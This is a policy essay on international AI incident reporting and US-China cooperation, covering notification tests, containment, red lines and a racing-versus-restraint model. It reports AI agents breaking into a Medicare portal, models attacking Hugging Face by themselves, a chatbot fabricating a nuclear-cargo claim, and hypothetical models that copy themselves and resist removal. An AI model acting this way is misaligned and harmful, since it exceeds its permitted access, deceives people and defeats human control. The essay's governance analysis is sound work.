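**Detection.** The first people to notice an emergency are likely to work for the developer, the cloud company renting out the computers, or the organisation whose system the agent entered. Governments usually hear later. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until radiation had set off alarms at a power station in Sweden. Countries can't measure an agent running on servers abroad the way they can measure fallout from a neighbour. They therefore need to agree which records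 developers and cloud companies must keep, so that somebody can later reconstruct what an agent did.

**Deciding whether an event is serious.** The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), include a quick test. Officials ask whether an event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, they must report it.

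A similar test for AI would have caught the Medicare breach, which a test based only on the size of the damage would have missed. The direct effects were minor, so the answer to the first question would be no. But it was unusual for an AI agent to break into a government health portal, and the fault could have appeared elsewhere because the same developer's agents work for customers all over the world.

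**Telling other states.** Treaties of this kind bind governments, so a company has to warn its own government, which then warns other countries. Suppose the company has 24 hours to report, and its government then has the time allowed by the health regulations: 48 hours to assess an urgent event and 24 hours to notify. The affected country would hear within four days. That would be much faster than three months, but too slow for an agent that is still active. The government should send a short first alert before it finishes its assessment, even though some alerts will turn out to be wrong.

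**Containment.** A developer can stop an AI agent on its own servers in minutes. If criminals use a published model to run an agent on rented computers, only the cloud company can stop it quickly, and that company may be in a third country. The victim's government might want to disable the server on its own, which the host country could mistake for a cyberattack. States should agree in advance on who can order a shutdown, and promise to warn each other before disabling machines on foreign territory. Whoever stops the agent should also save its logs, if there is time, because a shutdown can destroy the evidence.

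Many governments have nobody who could investigate a breach involving an AI agent. A 1986 treaty on assistance after nuclear accidents deals with the same problem by having countries identify in advance the experts and equipment they could send. The country that asks for help directs it on its own territory, which makes asking easier for governments that fear losing control. AI safety institutes could keep a similar list of people who know how to examine a misbehaving agent.

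Civil aviation has the best model for reviewing an emergency. Under international rules, investigators issue a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and try to finish the full report within a year. They investigate to prevent future accidents and leave blame to others. The country where the aircraft was designed also takes part, wherever the crash happened. Under an equivalent rule for AI, American and Australian experts would have investigated the Medicare breach together.

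### What nuclear and health treaties require

Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the nuclear counterpart of the health regulations, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, five months after Chernobyl.

| | Early Notification Convention (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radioactive material that crosses or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | Two "yes" answers to the four questions, or any case of a few listed diseases, such as smallpox |
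| Deadline | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of assessing the event |
| Who must hear | The IAEA and the states that may be affected | WHO, which can inform other states |
| Content | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its likely cause, the size of the release and forecasts of its spread | Type and source of the risk, laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and measures taken |
| Contact | An office that is always reachable | An office that is always reachable |
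| Unofficial reports | No special procedure | WHO can ask a state about them, and the state must reply within 24 hours |
| Penalty for silence | None | None |

The health regulations are the better model for AI in two respects. Their trigger covers unusual events that have not yet caused harm, whereas the nuclear trigger would probably have missed the Medicare breach. They also give an outside body the right to ask questions. This matters for AI because the first sign of trouble may well be a victim's complaint or a researcher's blog post, and a government that has heard a rumour needs someone who is obliged to respond to it.

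Under the nuclear convention, countries can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would probably have a similar gap, because armed forces are no more likely to welcome a duty to report failures of their AI.

Neither treaty punishes a state that stays silent, and states miss the deadlines. WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January. Reporting promptly can also hurt a state. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, and within days many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that expects other countries to ban its companies' AI products after an alert has a similar reason to keep quiet. An AI agreement should therefore leave states worse off if they stay silent than if they report,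 for instance by ruling out trade restrictions based solely on a prompt report.

### The US-China agreement of September 2026

China and the United States, the two countries where this matters most, now have the beginnings of an arrangement. Their officials first discussed AI as part of trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed.

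The Chinese text, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026. The White House text is almost the same, but it uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI" and schedules the next exchange "by" November rather than in November. Since the Americans use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, the term probably doesn't narrow the agreement.

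The texts' omissions are more important. The White House document does not define what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). As late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

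The two sides may also disagree about who decides which incidents warrant an alert. Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (王智远, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that China will not let one side set that standard alone. A joint test such as the four health questions would help because either government could apply it to the same facts.

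The same commentary retells CNN's account of a near miss earlier in 2026. An American military analyst had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst realised the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the channel. But it shows that a dangerous incident can happen without a rogue agent, and a channel reserved for models that escape control would not cover such a case. The two countries' armed forces have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which might cover it.

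In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a sensible list of what to settle next. It wanted the November talks to define a major risk, decide which incidents each side must report, how fast and with what information, and set consequences for failing to report. Someone close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that there had been too little time in September for such details.

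### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use a dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The main result Bessent reported afterwards was instead that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described it in a television interview, and his description leaves open what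 counts as a major operation or as involvement, which could include an officer having ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, without listing any. At the same meeting, Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

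It is unclear whether the Dialogue held its November session. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the summit, still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. By early December neither government seems to have announced a session, a definition of an incident or the opening of the channel. Officials may have met privately, but an unannounced channel with unpublished triggers is of little use to a company deciding whether to report something. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

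Earlier talks give reason for caution. The dialogue that began in Geneva in May 2024 ended after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The delegations had also been mismatched. The United States sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The new dialogue began under the trade talks, which meet often and have the attention of senior officials, but a dispute over tariffs could halt it just when it is needed.

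### What a working channel would need

The missing details would fit on a page or two. A workable version might look like this:

1. Each government names a permanent office with technical staff on duty day and night. Career officials run it, so that it survives an election.
2. The two sides list what they must report. The list could include an agent from one country loose in the other's hospitals or power grid, the theft of a frontier model's weights, and an AI error that has set armed forces moving.
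3. A first alert goes out within 24 hours of discovery. It says which system is involved, what it can reach and whether anyone has stopped it.
4. Fuller reports follow as the facts become clear, and each side must answer the other's questions within a day.
5. An alert is not an admission of fault, and the receiver keeps technical details secret until someone has fixed the flaw.
6. The offices test the line constantly and rehearse an invented incident twice a year.

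The last item has a good precedent. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, and its operators have exchanged routine test messages around the clock, so they would discover a fault before they needed the line in a crisis.

Most of this carries little risk for either side, because an alert reveals what went wrong, not how to build a better model. A government might still send a false alert to make its rival shut down a useful system, or ask questions to find weak points in the other's defences. Letting each side decide how to respond would limit the first problem, and letting it withhold details of its own networks would limit the second. ThePrint quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who thought that simply sharing observations and monitoring incidents together would be an important starting point.

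### Limits agreed in advance

A channel helps after something has gone wrong, but several groups want governments to agree beforehand on what AI systems must never do or how far developers may go.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, have made two of the main proposals. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 set out five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about whether they could do any of these things. The Venice statement of September 2024, on emergency preparedness, called for an international body to ensure that every state adopts a minimum set of precautions, including tripwires, which work like capability thresholds.

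The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is broader and less specific. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN scientific panel, announced it at the United Nations that September with more than 200 prominent supporters. It asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its concerns include engineered pandemics and present harms such as disinformation and the manipulation of children.

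Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is by far the most detailed. It would stop the growth of frontier AI through the training limits described earlier, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

| Proposal | Trigger | Obligation | Verification | Response to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | An AI system could cross one of five red lines | Governments and developers prevent it | National registers of large models and training runs, with international audits | Loss of access to global markets |
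| Venice statement | A model passes an early-warning threshold | The developer shows that it is safe, and states keep emergency plans ready | Registration and disclosure at first, stricter methods later | Penalties, such as loss of market access |
| Global Call | Left to negotiators | Governments agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | Left to negotiators | "Robust enforcement", without details |
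| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training above a fixed amount of computing | Stop above the upper limit, and accept monitoring above the lower one | Tracking of AI chips, monitoring of any cluster equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers | Steps that rise from trade restrictions to disabling the equipment, by force if necessary |

The red lines are hard to apply, even though they are easy to agree with. The Beijing statement says that no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face by themselves, but it is arguable whether the loss was "serious" and whether a model crosses the line by having the ability or only by using it. A later statement by the same scientists, from Shanghai in July 2025, recognised the problem and called for specific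 and verifiable red lines. Unless governments settle such questions in advance, each will decide after an incident that its own company did not cross a red line.

The treaty avoids these arguments because inspectors can count chips. But its limits would also stop much harmless work, and the final steps in enforcing it could start the kind of conflict that cooperation is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

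The Global Call's deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have no general agreement on red lines. The presidents' understanding about military decisions comes closest, but it covers only one use of AI in two countries.

### When is restraint worth it?

Governments hesitate over such limits because a rival might ignore them. A simple model can show that whether this is a good reason to hesitate depends largely on how dangerous each side thinks the race is.

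Suppose two countries each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. The scores below are invented, and they measure how much better or worse off a country is than if both held back:

- A country that races alone gains 30 in markets and military advantage, and the one left behind loses 40.
- If both race, neither gets ahead, but each gains 10 from faster progress.
- Each racing country adds a chance of a catastrophe that would cost both of them 1,000.

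If the chance is 1%, for example, a country that races alone scores 30 minus 1% of 1,000, or 20. The table shows the first country's scores, and the second country's are the same with the roles reversed.

| First country | Second country | 0.2% chance per racer | 1% | 4% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 28 | 20 | −10 | −30 |
| Holds back | Races | −42 | −50 | −80 | −100 |
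| Races | Races | 6 | −10 | −70 | −110 |

If the chance is only 0.2%, racing is better whatever the other country does, and both gain when both race, so they would only lose benefits under a limit. With these figures, that remains true for any chance up to 0.5%.

At 1%, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets −10 instead of the 0 they could have had. A promise alone won't help them, because each has a reason to break it.

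At 4%, countries are no longer tempted to cheat. A country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since racing would leave it worse off by 10. But it should race if it expects its rival to race, because being left behind is slightly worse. Each country therefore needs reassurance about the other, and should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

Above 5% a country should hold back even if its rival doesn't. Its own racing would add more danger than it removed disadvantage.

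Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe fall across all four columns, and the two governments' estimates may fall in different ones. If China put the chance at 6% and the United States put it at 1%, China would hold back and the United States would race. Exchanging testing methods is valuable because, if both countries' scientists find the same dangerous ability in their models, their governments' estimates may move into the same column.

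The model treats each country as a single player making one choice, but real governments choose repeatedly, companies have their own aims, and a third country could join the race. It also assumes that a lead is worth the same at every level of danger. A government that thought the winner would permanently dominate the world would score racing alone far above 30, and would then race at 4% as well.

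### The case that rivals will cheat

History partly supports the sceptics. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, as Russia's president admitted in 1992. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did have inspections, and the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile from 2008 onwards, and left the treaty in 2019. Both the Soviet violation and the alleged Russian one happened when no inspections were taking place.

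The model shows how much inspection would be enough. In the 1% column, where cheating is tempting, a successful cheat gains 20 and a failed one loses 10, assuming that a country caught early gains no lead because its rival starts racing too. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below two-thirds. If other countries also impose sanctions that increase the cheat's loss by 20, that threshold falls to 40%. Inspection can therefore be imperfect, but it has to catch violations before the cheat has pulled ahead.

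That may be harder with AI than with missiles. Very large data centres are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But as algorithms improve, a site too small to attract attention today might be dangerous in a few years. Scher and colleagues accept that better algorithms could weaken their scheme.

The United States is instead relying on its lead in AI for protection. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and three days before the Shenzhen summit his government tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The companies reason similarly. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese firms might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk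 after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A lead protects against a hostile rival but not against an accident in the leader's own laboratory, and it gives the rival a reason to hurry.

Limits also do some harm even when everyone follows them. A halt would delay new medicines and better tools for finding software flaws, and poorer countries would wait longer for capable models in their own languages. People who put the danger below half a percent are right, on their own assumptions, to think this harm outweighs the benefit.

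A conditional limit is easier to accept because neither government gives up anything until a warning sign appears. As with a capability threshold, the two governments could agree to it even if they disagree about the danger. For example, they could agree that if either one's testers find a model that can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal, both will suspend training of stronger models for 60 days while experts compare results. The country that finds such a model first would have to report it honestly, even though the report would give its rival a reason for an inspection. The agreement is therefore unlikely to work without the incident channel, and probably needs inspections too.

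The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that "both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe," but she thought their competition made aggressive joint action very difficult. That seems right for a general halt, but it is a less persuasive objection to alerts and conditional limits, which leave the competition largely as it is.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House, the London think tank, has argued that it may take a crisis to make agreement on AI possible. Past emergencies give the argument some weight. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the world close to nuclear war, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline eight months later. Countries adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. They adopted the present International Health Regulations two years after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a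 deadly respiratory disease.

In two of these cases, though, much of the work was done before the crisis. The IAEA had issued guidelines on notification and mutual assistance by early 1985, but governments had left them voluntary. WHO's members had asked for new health regulations in 1995, eight years before SARS. The emergencies gave governments the political will to act, and officials already had drafts ready.

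Even a terrible crisis does not guarantee a good agreement. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments did not adopt a pandemic treaty until May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. They postponed the most disputed part, on sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them.

Governments might find it especially hard to learn from an AI crisis. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down American hospitals, investigators could need weeks to establish who was responsible, while politicians would want to blame someone the same day. The attack might lead the two governments to cooperate, or it might convince Washington that Beijing was behind it and end their talks. And if the first real crisis is the permanent loss of control over AI that some researchers fear, nobody will be able to learn from it.

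The events of 2026 support a weaker version of the Chatham House argument. Within months of the attack on Hugging Face and the breach in Australia, the United States and China had agreed to a channel and a dialogue, even though no catastrophe had forced them to. These smaller shocks seem to have been enough to start talks, but the talks have so far not produced binding limits or even a definition of an incident.

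Governments can make better use of the next shock by drafting an agreement now. A draft with agreed questions, deadlines and contact offices would take a few officials some months, and ministers who can't sign it today could do so within days of an emergency. Someone would have to revise it every year, because a trigger written for 2026 models will soon be out of date.
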